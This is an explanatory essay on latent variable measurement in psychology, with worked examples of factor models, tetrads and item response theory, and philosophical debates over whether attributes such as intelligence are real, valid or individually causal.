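# Can Unobserved Psychological Attributes Be Inferred from Their Manifestations? Latent Variables as a Measurement Strategy

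## What is a latent variable, and how is one inferred from what people do?

Psychologists study many attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as depression, intelligence and extraversion. They can observe behaviour, such as the symptoms a patient reports, the answers a pupil gives, or how often someone starts a conversation with a stranger. To infer the attribute from the behaviour, they use statistical models that include a latent variable. A latent variable has no values in the data and is used to explain why the variables in the data are associated with each other.

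Depression is a typical case. The PHQ-9, a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for it, has one item for each of nine symptoms. People who report low mood also tend to report tiredness, loss of pleasure and, less reliably, thoughts of suicide. One explanation is that people differ in a single respect, the severity of their depression, and that each symptom is a manifestation (or indicator) of it. *The value of distinct depressive symptoms (PHQ‐9) to differentiate depression severity*, a study of cancer survivors, used a model with severity as the single latent variable. Fatigue correlated with severity at 0.80, depressed mood at 0.79, loss of pleasure at 0.77 and suicidality at 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers estimated these correlations from the questionnaire answers alone, without measuring severity directly.

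Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, proposes that a variable is latent if the sample at hand contains no values for it. A latent variable can therefore become observed, as temperature did once someone built an accurate thermometer. Bollen adds that researchers who distrust unobserved variables use them all the time, since the error term in an ordinary regression is one. That is fair, but an error term is only whatever the equation leaves out, and a psychologist who speaks of someone's level of depression usually means much more than that.

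### Spearman's schoolboys

The method goes back to Charles Spearman, who resigned as a British army officer and took up psychology at 34. His samples were very small, and he worked without matrix algebra (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*).

Several earlier researchers had found little or no relation between simple laboratory tests, such as telling two tones or two weights apart, and the intelligence that teachers saw in class. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman attributed much of this to poor measurement. Random error in either variable pulls a correlation towards zero, so he divided the observed correlation by a term that reflects how well repeated measurements of each thing agree. To show that this worked, he had a man and a woman fire at numbered bands on a target, both aiming at the same series of numbers. The man's hits correlated with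 the woman's at only 0.52. The man's own rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, and 0.52 divided by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 is almost exactly 1. One could therefore infer from the scattered hits that both had aimed at the same series. Spearman made the same kind of argument about intelligence, but there he could not check the inference, because no one can observe intelligence directly.

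His main data came from a preparatory school with 33 boys, 22 of them in the central analysis. He had their examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a test of pitch discrimination (how finely they could tell two tones apart), and a ranking of their musical ability. All the correlations were positive. Classics correlated at 0.83 with French, 0.70 with mathematics, 0.66 with pitch discrimination and 0.63 with music, while English correlated with the same four at 0.67, 0.64, 0.54 and 0.51. The correlations decrease in the same order for both subjects, and each is higher for classics than for English, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.24.

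Spearman called the pattern a Hierarchy and explained it by a common source. If every subject depends on that source, and classics depends on it more than English does, then classics will correlate more strongly with every other subject, and in the same proportion each time. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that anything else that contributes to performance in an activity is specific to that activity. His evidence was thin, because with so few boys a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of more than 0.1. The table was therefore so neat partly by luck, and Spearman himself wanted far more data before anyone accepted the conclusion as a general principle.

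### One factor and four tests

Spearman's idea became the one-factor model. In the notation that Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, uses, with small changes, the equation for one test is

x = λF + e

where x is a person's score on the test and F is that person's value on the latent variable, which in this model goes by the name of factor. The loading λ (lambda) is the weight that links the two. The error e covers everything else that went into the score, from a skill that only this test calls for to a bad night's sleep. If all the scores and the factor are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the loading is simply the correlation between test and factor. Loadings vary with the indicator and with the people: in *Analyzing the psychometric properties of the PHQ-9 using item response theory*, a study of Chinese adolescents, they ran from 0.595 for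 trouble concentrating to 0.755 for fatigue.

The model also needs an assumption about the errors, local independence: among people with the same value of F, the indicators are unrelated. An observed common cause makes the idea easier to see. In a primary school, shoe size and reading score correlate, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among children of exactly the same age the correlation should vanish. Written out for k indicators, the assumption is

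P(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ | F) = P(x₁ | F) × P(x₂ | F) × … × P(xₖ | F)

so that once F is known, a person's result on one test gives no further help in predicting the result on another. Bollen distinguishes this strong form from a weaker one, which requires only that no linear correlation remain, and the factor model can make do with the weaker. Either can fail for quite mundane reasons. In one of Bollen's examples, a questionnaire about morale and sense of belonging, the answer to each question partly drives the answer to the next.

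With age, a researcher can pick out the seven-year-olds and check directly, but nobody can identify the people whose F is exactly 1, so the check for F has to use the correlations.

Suppose that a very large group of pupils takes four tests, and that one factor lies behind them with loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for analogies, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for pattern puzzles. To find the correlation between vocabulary and analogies, multiply their two equations together and average over all the pupils:

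average of (λ₁F + e₁)(λ₂F + e₂) = λ₁λ₂ × average of F²

The other terms average to zero because the errors are uncorrelated with F and with each other. The average of F² is 1, so the correlation is the product of the two loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Multiplying the loadings for each of the other pairs gives the remaining correlations in the table.

| | Vocabulary | Analogies | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
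|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Analogies (0.7) | 0.56 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | | 0.30 |
| Puzzles (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | |

One factor makes every column of such a table a multiple of every other column, diagonal aside, as Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, explains. Here the vocabulary figures are 0.8/0.7 times the analogies figures: 0.48 against 0.42, and 0.40 against 0.35. This is Spearman's Hierarchy without the noise. It follows that if one splits the four tests into two pairs and multiplies the correlations within the pairs, the way of pairing makes no difference:

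- vocabulary with analogies, arithmetic with puzzles: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- vocabulary with arithmetic, analogies with puzzles: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary with puzzles, analogies with arithmetic: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Each product contains all four loadings once, so all three must agree. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman called the difference between two such products the tetrad difference, and he tested for a general factor by checking whether these differences were zero. The calculation uses only observed correlations, but its result can still contradict the claim that F is there. If arithmetic and puzzles had correlated at 0.50 instead of 0.30, perhaps because both have a strict time limit, the first product would have been 0.28 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and no set of four loadings could have reproduced the table.

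The same kind of calculation gives the loadings. Multiplying vocabulary's correlation with analogies by its correlation with arithmetic, then dividing by the correlation between analogies and arithmetic, gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, the square of vocabulary's loading of 0.8. Using puzzles in place of arithmetic gives 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35, which is also 0.64. Real samples never agree this exactly, and Spearman called the allowance for sampling error the greatest trouble in the whole development of his doctrine. Current software compares the entire table of correlations with the one the model implies and tests the discrepancy.

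A second, more awkward complication is that some tests are so alike that they share more than the general factor. Spearman's clearest case was crossing out every *a* on a printed page and crossing out every *e*; another was marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation. Such pairs break the tetrad equation. He counted two performances as different only while the equation held. This is a reasonable way to find overlaps, but anyone who applies it freely can blame every failed tetrad on an overlap and keep the general factor regardless of the data. Researchers still face this temptation, because they can let two errors correlate after seeing that a model fits badly.

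### Answers that are only yes or no

Many items allow just two answers: right or wrong, symptom present or absent. A weighted sum plus error suits these poorly. Item response theory (IRT) instead gives the probability of each answer, and its two-parameter logistic model has the form

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here exp means the number 2.718… raised to the power in brackets, and θ (theta) is the latent variable, as F was before. The parameter b is the item's difficulty, or its severity if the item is a symptom. *Psychometric Performance of a Substance Use Symptom Checklist* defines it as the level of the latent variable at which a patient has a 50 percent chance of reporting the symptom. The parameter a is the item's discrimination. The higher it is, the more sharply the item separates people above level b from people below it.

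If a symptom has a = 1.5 and b = 1, then the exponent for a person of average severity (θ = 0) is 1.5, and the probability of reporting the symptom is 1/(1 + exp(1.5)) = 1/5.48, or 0.18. The probability rises to 0.50 at θ = 1 and 0.82 at θ = 2. If the discrimination, a, were only 0.5, the probabilities at θ = 0 and θ = 2 would be 0.38 and 0.62, and the symptom would be a much weaker sign of severity.

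Under local independence, as before, two symptoms can be related in the population although they are unrelated at each level of θ. Suppose both symptoms have the first set of values, and half the population is at θ = 0 and half at θ = 2. At the lower level 3 percent of people have both symptoms (0.18 × 0.18), and at the higher level 67 percent do. Across the whole population 35 percent have both. Each symptom is present in half the people, so only 25 percent would have both if the symptoms were unrelated in the population.

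Letting discrimination vary between items does not always improve a model's fit by much. For a new depression questionnaire, *The development and initial validation of self‐report measures of ICD‐11 depressive episode* compared the two-parameter model with a simpler one in which all items discriminate equally. A formal test favoured the two-parameter model, but both fitted well, scoring 0.994 and 0.995 on a fit index whose usual maximum is 1. The first item had a difficulty of 1.19, so only a person more than one standard deviation above average would have an even chance of endorsing it.

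### Scoring a person

Loadings and difficulties describe tests, so to describe one pupil, a researcher has to use the model to estimate F from that pupil's scores. The regression method weights each score in proportion to λ/(1 − λ²), so tests with higher loadings and smaller errors count for more. In the four-test example, the weights are 0.480, 0.296, 0.202 and 0.144. A pupil one standard deviation above average in vocabulary and analogies, and average in the other two, gets an estimate of 0.78, while a pupil with the opposite pattern gets 0.35. In IRT, researchers usually find the value of θ that makes the person's answers most probable, sometimes adding an assumption about how θ varies in the population.

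These estimates depend on the method. The regression method pulls scores towards the average, so pupils whose F is really 1 will get 0.78 on average. Bartlett's method, the main alternative, gives them 1 on average, but its scores vary more. *Thinking twice about sum scores* (McNeish and Wolf, 2020) repeats the advice to use Bartlett's scores when the attribute is the outcome of a later analysis and regression scores when it is the predictor.

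A deeper problem is called factor indeterminacy. The four tests account for only 78 percent of the variance of F, and the other 22 percent could come from any source unrelated to the tests. Adding this missing part to the estimated part gives one version of F, and subtracting it gives another. Both versions satisfy the model perfectly, yet they correlate at only 0.57. The same data and loadings are therefore compatible with quite different orderings of the pupils. More tests reduce the indeterminacy, but Bollen notes that it disappears only under conditions that hardly ever hold, such as an infinite number of observed variables.

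Most psychologists avoid this by adding up the answers. A sum score treats the two pupils above as equal, because both score 2. McNeish and Wolf argue that adding up is itself a very restrictive latent variable model, in which every item has the same loading and the same error variance, and that it needs the same justification as any other model. Using six ability tests that 301 pupils took in the 1930s, they compared sum scores with scores from a one-factor model with free loadings. The two sets of scores shared only 76 percent of their variance. Much of that gap probably arose because the tests measured both verbal ability and speed. When McNeish and Wolf separated these, the speed sums correlated with the speed factor scores at 0.985.

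Even then, they report, the choice changed a conclusion. Pupils at one of the two schools were significantly faster by sum scores (p = 0.02) but not by factor scores (p = 0.07). The estimated gap fell only from 0.28 to 0.26 standard deviations, so the conclusion changed mostly because the p-value crossed 0.05.

The sum score also has defenders. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) points out that in many widely used IRT models, people with a higher sum score are at least as likely as people with a lower one to lie above any given level of the latent variable θ. This stochastic ordering is often enough to rank a large group roughly. But it holds only if such a model is true of the test, so the sum score depends on the latent variable for its meaning and cannot replace it.

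### Components and formative models

Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis, and many researchers have used one as if it were the other. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with the weights chosen to keep as much of their total variance as possible. The first component of the four tests correlates with them at 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65. All four figures are higher than the factor loadings because the component includes each test's own error. The component also reproduces the correlations between tests poorly, since it isn't designed to explain them. For vocabulary and analogies, it implies a correlation of about 0.65 (0.83 × 0.79), but the actual correlation is 0.56. Any table of correlations has a first component, whether or not the tetrads agree, so finding one is not evidence of a common cause.

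Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, gives an example from personality research. Component analyses of many personality scales often return five components, the "Big Five", and leading researchers described these as biologically based tendencies that cause behaviour. When they tested a model with five latent factors, the data did not support it, and they concluded that something was wrong with the test. Borsboom objects that a component is a weighted sum of scores, so it cannot cause those scores. He is right, but a poor fit counts against the particular model tested and does not by itself show that the five traits are absent.

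This is because the arrows run in opposite directions in reflective and formative models. In a reflective model the attribute produces the indicators, as quantitative reasoning produces the results on several reasoning tests. In a formative model the indicators make up the attribute. Bollen gives the example of time spent with friends, family and colleagues, which together make up time spent in social interaction. The textbook chapter *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics* uses the example of socioeconomic status, which consists of income, education and place of residence.

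The choice between reflective and formative indicators has practical consequences. A pay rise raises a person's socioeconomic status, whereas memorising the answers to one vocabulary test does not improve verbal ability. Leaving out one of several good reasoning tests loses some precision, but leaving out income changes what "socioeconomic status" means. Formative indicators also need not correlate, so the argument from tetrads does not apply to them. Nearly all measurement in psychology assumes the reflective direction, according to Bollen, and most of it does so without testing that assumption.

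### What the correlations leave open

Even if the tetrads agree, the loadings are high and every pupil has a score, it is still unclear what the latent variable refers to, if anything. Spearman acknowledged that such results settle little. He defined g, his general factor, "by site rather than by nature", that is, as whatever the tests had in common, and compared naming it to staking money on the back of a card without looking at the face. Some psychologists take a well-established factor for a real property of people, while Revelle calls factors "convenient fictions" that organise a table of correlations.

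Agreement among the tetrads also does not show that a single factor produced the correlations. By 1927 Spearman was already answering the suggestion that many small elements, combining by chance, would produce the same pattern. Symptoms may also correlate because one leads to another, as when insomnia causes fatigue, which makes it hard to concentrate.

The factor model represents everything that happens between the factor F and the observed score x with one loading and an error term. A pupil may read the question, remember something or fail to, guess, get bored, or change an answer. Two pupils can approach a question in entirely different ways and get the same mark.

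## Must the attribute be real for the inference to make sense?

When Denny Borsboom began a doctorate in Amsterdam on what latent variables refer to, he was surprised to find no thorough analysis of the question. According to his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the literature dealt with it mostly in footnotes or in paragraphs marked as optional. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, he and his supervisors (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argue that latent variable models make sense only if one takes the latent variable to be real, that is, to exist whether or not anyone measures it.

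### A symbol, a number and an attribute

Their argument starts from an ambiguity in the term "latent variable". In its formal sense, a latent variable is a term in an equation, such as F in the factor model or θ in item response theory. If we assume that the model produced the scores, we can derive from the equation how the scores would behave and how to estimate the loadings. These results are mathematical and hold whatever people are like. In its empirical sense, a latent variable is a number that a psychologist calculates from someone's answers, usually as a weighted sum. The 0.78 that one pupil received in the four-test example is a latent variable in this sense, although it is not hidden.

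Psychologists usually call the weighted sum an estimate of the latent variable. When they give an IQ test, they want to estimate intelligence, which, if it exists, is part of the world rather than the algebra. Connecting the algebraic symbol to the weighted sum therefore also requires an ontological sense of "latent variable", an account of what the symbol stands for.

That account cannot come from the data, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of scores. In the four-test example, the calculation required only that F have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A continuous scale of ability can meet this condition, but so can a population with two kinds of pupil, half at F = 1 and half at F = −1, and the correlations are the same in both cases. Borsboom and colleagues cite the general result that a model that sorts people into types can imply the same correlations as a factor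 model if it has one more type than the factor model has factors. Correlations alone therefore cannot distinguish the Big Five personality factors from six personality types. They also cite a 1978 demonstration that used people's coin tosses as test items. The results fit the Rasch model, an IRT model in which all items discriminate equally, perfectly, even though people presumably do not differ in their ability to throw heads.

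The researcher has to add an interpretation of the latent variable. An operationalist holds that it is only the weighted sum. A constructivist holds that it is a product of the human mind, possibly useful, that need not exist apart from measurement. A realist holds that it exists independently of the test and affects the answers.

### Operationalism and the useful summary

Operationalism goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept means the same as the operations used to measure it. If so, every set of items defines its own latent variable. In a test with items a, b and c, the pair a and b would define one variable and the pair b and c another, so nobody could formulate the hypothesis that a single variable underlies all three. In adaptive testing, a computer picks harder or easier questions depending on the candidate's earlier answers and reports everyone's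 result on a single scale. This would make no sense under operationalism, because candidates who saw different questions would have taken tests of different things.

This is a good argument against strict operationalism, but few psychologists are that strict. Far more are instrumentalists, who use factors to summarise data or make predictions and leave open whether the factors are real. Revelle's phrase "convenient fictions" reflects a similar view. Borsboom and colleagues reply that an instrumentalist has no principled reason to take the weights from a latent variable model rather than from anywhere else. This seems to overlook people who want to reproduce a table of correlations with as few numbers as possible. They have an excellent reason to use factor loadings, because four loadings reproduce all six correlations in the example exactly, whereas the first principal component does not.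 But the instrumentalist has no explanation of why four numbers are enough, and therefore no reason to expect a fifth test to fit the same pattern.

### What there is to be wrong about

The argument against constructivism is that it cannot easily explain error. Suppose that a one-factor model fits an intelligence test, and that John's weighted score is higher than his sister Jane's. The psychologist concludes that John is more intelligent. According to the theory, this conclusion could be mistaken, and one can even calculate how likely such mistakes are. But if the psychologist constructed John's and Jane's positions, it is hard to see what the mistake would be. Estimating a loading raises the same problem, since it means trying to find a value that is already there. According to Borsboom and colleagues, Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as degree of belief, does not solve the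 problem. A Bayesian's probabilities for the possible values must add up to 1, which amounts to certainty that one of those values is correct.

A constructivist can answer that a model need not be true, as long as it fits the observations. In reply, the article presents two models that imply the same covariances, one with a single latent variable and the other with two correlated ones. If "true" means only "fits the observations", then assuming that one model is true is the same as assuming that the other is. One could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one. Borsboom and colleagues admit that this need not trouble a constructivist, who doesn't believe the variables are real. They are more critical of the saying that all models are false. It sounds anti-realist but usually isn't, because calling a model misspecified supposes that some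 other specification would have been right.

The argument from error establishes only that there is a fact to be wrong about, and that fact need not cause what we observe. A meteorologist can be wrong about a town's average rainfall, although the average doesn't cause the rain. Similarly, one could define John's true score as his average over all the questions of this kind that anyone might have asked him. A short test could give the wrong value for that average even if no underlying attribute caused his answers.

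The choice of model is better evidence of realism. Anyone who chooses a reflective model of dominance over a formative one has assumed that people agree they would make a good military leader because they are dominant. Dominance then comes before the answers, so it cannot have been constructed from them.

None of this shows that any psychological attribute exists. Borsboom and colleagues say that researchers can accept that a model fits well without believing in the latent variable. They claim to have shown that the realist reading is the natural one, but not that it is the only one possible. Researchers who use the model for measurement assume that the attribute exists, much as they routinely analyse data as if they had drawn a random sample. Hood (2008) reaches a similar conclusion in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* by looking at how psychologists work. He argues that they commit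 themselves to treating abilities as real, whatever philosophy they profess, and that this commitment is "innocuous and productive".

### Validity without degrees

If a test can only measure what exists, the definition of a valid test should require that the attribute exist. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) calls a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it causally produce variation in the test's outcomes. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. A questionnaire about the temperament of people's star signs is not valid, however consistent the answers, because there is no such temperament. A bathroom scale is not a valid test of patience because, even if patience exists, variations in it do not move the pointer.

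Borsboom concedes in his dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the argument, that this may seem almost trivial. But it conflicts with most of what validity theorists had been writing. Samuel Messick's influential 1989 definition made validity a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on test scores. Borsboom objects that validity is the property being judged, and that judging it is validation. In his view, a test either has this property or lacks it, so there are no degrees of validity. A very erratic thermometer is still a valid measure of temperature, just not a good one. Psychologists usually validate a test by correlating its scores with measures of other attributes, but the 2004 article argues that they should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores.

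Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh were less sure earlier, in *Validity and Truth*. They already held that a test is valid if its scores measure the attribute, but they thought that the meaning of "measure" depended on one's theory of measurement. Most or all psychological tests are invalid under the strictest theory they considered, while every test is valid under a reading of classical test theory that identifies the attribute with a person's expected score. They found no compelling reason to prefer any of the theories and concluded that validity was partly a matter of choice. Borsboom retracted that conclusion in his dissertation.

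Michael Kane, a leading validity theorist, defends the approach that the 2004 article attacks. He holds that validation applies to an interpretation or use of the scores. One spells out the claims that lead from a performance to a conclusion and then checks the doubtful ones. For example, a college that uses a French test to place new students assumes that different examiners would give similar marks, that other questions of the same kind would have produced similar scores, and that students above the cut-off can cope with the advanced class. The college can check all of these claims, and none of them is about an attribute that causes the answers. Kane's approach requires evidence of such an attribute only when the interpretation includes one, and many do not. Checking claims like the college's seems sufficient for placement tests and licensing examinations, but it is not sufficient for a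 psychologist who claims that the test measures language aptitude and that aptitude explains who copes.

Klaas Sijtsma, whose defence of sum scores came up earlier, doubts that one can equate the latent variable with the attribute. He regards latent variables as summaries of the data. A latent variable gets its direct meaning from a mathematical model, whereas an attribute such as inductive reasoning belongs to a theory of how people think. If the model fits, that supports the hypothesis that inductive reasoning drives the answers, but researchers still need other evidence and their own judgement to get from the latent variable to the attribute. They could, for instance, write a second test with quite different items that should call on the same cognitive processes. Sijtsma also thinks that the causal definition demands detailed theories that psychologists rarely have. He and Borsboom largely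 agree on what a good fit proves, but disagree about whether the realist assumption is worth making before there is a good theory of the attribute.

Michael Maraun's objection would stand even if the theories were better. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, Maraun holds that the rules people lay down for using a word settle what counts as measuring the thing it names. Learning what "height" means includes learning how to measure height, so no experiment could reveal that rulers were the wrong instrument. "Intelligence" and "dominance" have no such rules. People apply these words to very varied behaviour, which they have never needed to measure in ordinary life. A factor model cannot make up for this, because it describes correlations between scores, and these do not establish whether the factor is what English speakers mean by "dominance". Maraun argues that finding this out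 requires examining how they use the word, which is not a statistical task.

A realist can reply that a word may refer to something whose nature its users do not know. People talked about heat, and built instruments to measure it, long before physicists could say what temperature was and correct the ordinary notion. Borsboom says that one of the main mistakes of validity theory is to confuse what a term refers to with what it means. But the temperature example works because the word turned out to refer to something. Maraun's charge is hard to answer when psychologists read through the items with high loadings, pick a word that seems to cover them, and report that they have measured what the word means.

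### What a probability of 0.70 means for John

Even if the realist is right and intelligence exists, the usual data do not show that it exists inside individual people, because they come from many people who each took a test once.

Borsboom and colleagues imagine that John's intelligence is two standard deviations below the population mean and that his probability of correctly answering "2 + 2 = …" is 0.70. One can read this probability in two ways. On the stochastic subject reading, it describes John himself, who would answer correctly 70 percent of the time if he were asked the question repeatedly and his memory were wiped each time. On the repeated sampling reading, it describes the population of people at John's level, 70 percent of whom answer correctly, though each of them might give the same answer every time.

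The data look the same either way, even with more items. If John's level gives a probability of 0.70 on each of two items, then by local independence 49 percent of the people at that level will solve both, 21 percent only the first, 21 percent only the second, and 9 percent neither. These percentages would result whether everyone at that level had a 0.70 chance on each item or the level contained four kinds of people in those proportions, each of whom always gave the same answers.

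Local homogeneity is the assumption that the same model holds for each individual as for the population. Ellis and van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that it does not follow from the other assumptions of a latent variable model. Researchers also cannot test it directly, because they would have to erase people's memories between repeated tests.

Borsboom and colleagues therefore accept that differences in intelligence between people can cause differences in their scores, but deny that the model supports the claim that John's intelligence causes John's answers. One of their reasons is that his position on the latent variable is a constant, and a constant cannot be a cause. This reason is not very convincing, because the slope of a roof is also constant and still makes the rain run off.

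Their better reason concerns what would happen if a person's position on the attribute changed. The data support the claim that a less intelligent person in Einstein's place would have scored lower, but not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. For height, both kinds of claim hold. Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man, so a change in his height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this, and intelligence is not one of the steps Einstein goes through when he completes a number series.

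To find out whether an attribute works as height does, one can measure the same people many times and fit a separate model to each person's data. Borsboom and colleagues classify constructs, their word for psychological attributes, by what such a study would find:

- A locally homogeneous construct has the same latent structure within each person over time as between people. Arousal may be an example, if I am more aroused today than yesterday in the same respect in which I am more aroused than my neighbour.
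- A locally heterogeneous construct has different structures in different people. Distress may vary along a single dimension in some people and along several in others.
- A locally irrelevant construct hardly changes within a person, so that repeated measurements vary only by error and have no structure to find. Highly stable traits would belong here.

They find it "slightly embarrassing" that psychologists cannot say with any certainty where intelligence or the Big Five belong. They suggest thinking of a stable trait that is locally irrelevant as an emergent property of the population that is absent from its individual members.

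### One person over time

Peter Molenaar has put the same problem in mathematical terms. A process is ergodic if averages over a long period for one person equal averages over many people at one moment. The processes that psychologists usually model are ergodic only if everyone follows the same dynamics, with the same parameters, and those dynamics stay constant over time. Learning and ageing violate the second requirement. Molenaar and Campbell's *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* argues that analyses of differences between people give no information about individuals except in the rare cases that meet such conditions. MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, an online guide from Utrecht University, quotes Molenaar's earlier conclusion, in a 2004 manifesto, that psychology lacked "the scientific study of the individual".

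Speed and accuracy, the example in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, show how far the two kinds of analysis can diverge. Faster people are often more accurate, yet anyone who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. Suppose that one measures both variables in many people every day. If each person's average is unrelated to that person's daily ups and downs, then

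covariance across people on one day = covariance of the personal averages + average covariance within persons

Suppose people's average speed and average accuracy each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8, and the daily fluctuations in speed and accuracy each have a variance of 0.5, with a covariance of −0.3. The correlation within each person is then −0.3/0.5 = −0.6, but the correlation across people on a single day is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33. A researcher with one day of data would report a positive correlation, although the correlation is negative within every person.

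Factor models can mislead in the same way. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which Molenaar and others gave each simulated person a different model, some with one factor, some with two, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the whole group excellently at any one time point. Molenaar and Campbell also fitted factor models to repeated Big Five questionnaires from real individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that this is one of several areas in which group results have failed to carry over to individuals.

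Strict ergodicity is a very high standard, though. Any trait on which people permanently differ violates it, because their long-run averages differ, so it is unsurprising that intelligence is not ergodic. Knowing how large the discrepancies are in practice is more useful.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, tested whether correlations across people also hold within individuals. They used six samples of 87 to 94 people and assessed each person as many times as there were people in the sample. They could therefore compare correlations across about ninety people with correlations across about ninety occasions in one person. The two kinds of correlation showed some agreement on average, but the variance among individuals was up to four times larger than in groups. *Person, Population, Mechanism* notes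 that fear and avoidance always correlated positively between people, but that the correlations within people varied much more. One subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people were apparently more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

Some of the extra spread is probably due to chance, because a person's answers on neighbouring occasions tend to resemble each other. Ninety such answers contain less information than answers from ninety different people, so correlations based on them vary more. Even so, a therapist who assumes that a particular patient avoids what they fear could be wrong.

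Following individuals over time does not settle questions of cause either. A bad night's sleep may worsen both mood and concentration the next day, so the two will correlate within that person even though neither affects the other. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* recommends starting with a formal statement of the theory, then working out which patterns it implies within people and which between them.

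### Weinberger's objection

In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger disputed that a latent variable could be a cause between people without being one within them. He used Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if intervening to set X to a different value, written do(X = x), would change Y. Weinberger argued that a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of that population, and therefore for at least one person. Smoking could not cause cancer in a population without causing it in anyone. Likewise, if differences in g cause differences in test scores, then an intervention on John's g should change John's score. If this is right, only locally homogeneous constructs could be causes.

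Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, replies that g, unlike smoking, is defined relative to other people. John could smoke even if he were the last person on Earth. But if g is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then "John's g is 1" means only that 84 percent of people are below him. One could therefore carry out do(g = 0) on John either by making him less intelligent or by making everyone else more intelligent until the population mean reaches his level. The second intervention sets John's g to 0 without any cause acting within him.

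Borsboom thinks causal claims about ranks generally work this way. Finishing first won Vincenzo Nibali the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France. He would not have won it if he had finished second, but he could have finished second without riding any differently if someone else had been faster.

The reply shows that a purely between-person cause is logically possible, but only if the test score is also expressed as a relative position, as Borsboom concedes. If John solves 40 items, he will still solve 40 after everyone else has improved, and only his rank will be lower. Intervening on the others therefore changes his standing on the test by changing their scores, but does not explain how he came to solve 40 items.

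Borsboom does not find the interpretation plausible or desirable either. He thinks it cannot support what psychologists do with latent variables, such as looking for genes for intelligence or studying the effect of antidepressants on depression. Under this interpretation, a drug could lower a patient's position on the latent variable by making everyone else more depressed, without helping the patient.

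## Can the same correlations arise without a common cause?

Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively. Psychologists call this the positive manifold and usually explain it by Spearman's general factor, g. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests, and most psychologists take it to represent a general mechanism that affects performance on all the tests. But tests may also correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes, or because abilities help one another to grow. Symptoms may correlate because one causes another. In these three cases, a one-factor model can fit the data even though no single attribute produces all the scores.

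### Tests that share ingredients

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point with dice. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, let the total of one set of dice stand for a boy's score on one test, and the total of another set for his score on a second test. If some dice counted towards both, the two tests correlated:

correlation = dice in common / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

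With 5 dice in common, a test of 20 dice and a test of 21 dice correlate at 5/√420, or 0.24.

Thomson composed ten tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 counted towards several, but none towards more than five of the ten, so there was no general factor. Yet the expected correlations formed a hierarchy that differed from a perfect one by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that it would take over a thousand subjects to tell the two apart. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for 36 imaginary boys, and he applied the test by which Spearman recognised a general factor, which was whether the columns of the correlation table correlated with each other at about 1. The four pairs of columns that met Spearman's standard gave an average of 1.04. (Spearman's correction for sampling error can push the figure above 1.)

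Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, so the experiment showed only that such a pattern was possible. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. In later versions he left the overlaps to chance. Suppose that the mind contains N independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, that people vary equally on each of them, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test draws on. If one test draws at random on a proportion p₁ of the elements and another on a proportion p₂, they will share about p₁p₂N elements. The formula for dice then gives

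correlation = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

Let the proportions be 0.64 for vocabulary, 0.49 for analogies, 0.36 for arithmetic and 0.25 for pattern puzzles. If there are 10,000 elements, vocabulary draws on 6,400, analogies on 4,900, and the two share about 3,136. Their correlation is 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. The correlations for the other five pairs are 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. These are the same correlations that a single factor produced in the four-test example, and the tetrad products are again equal. But only about 282 of the 10,000 elements enter all four tests.

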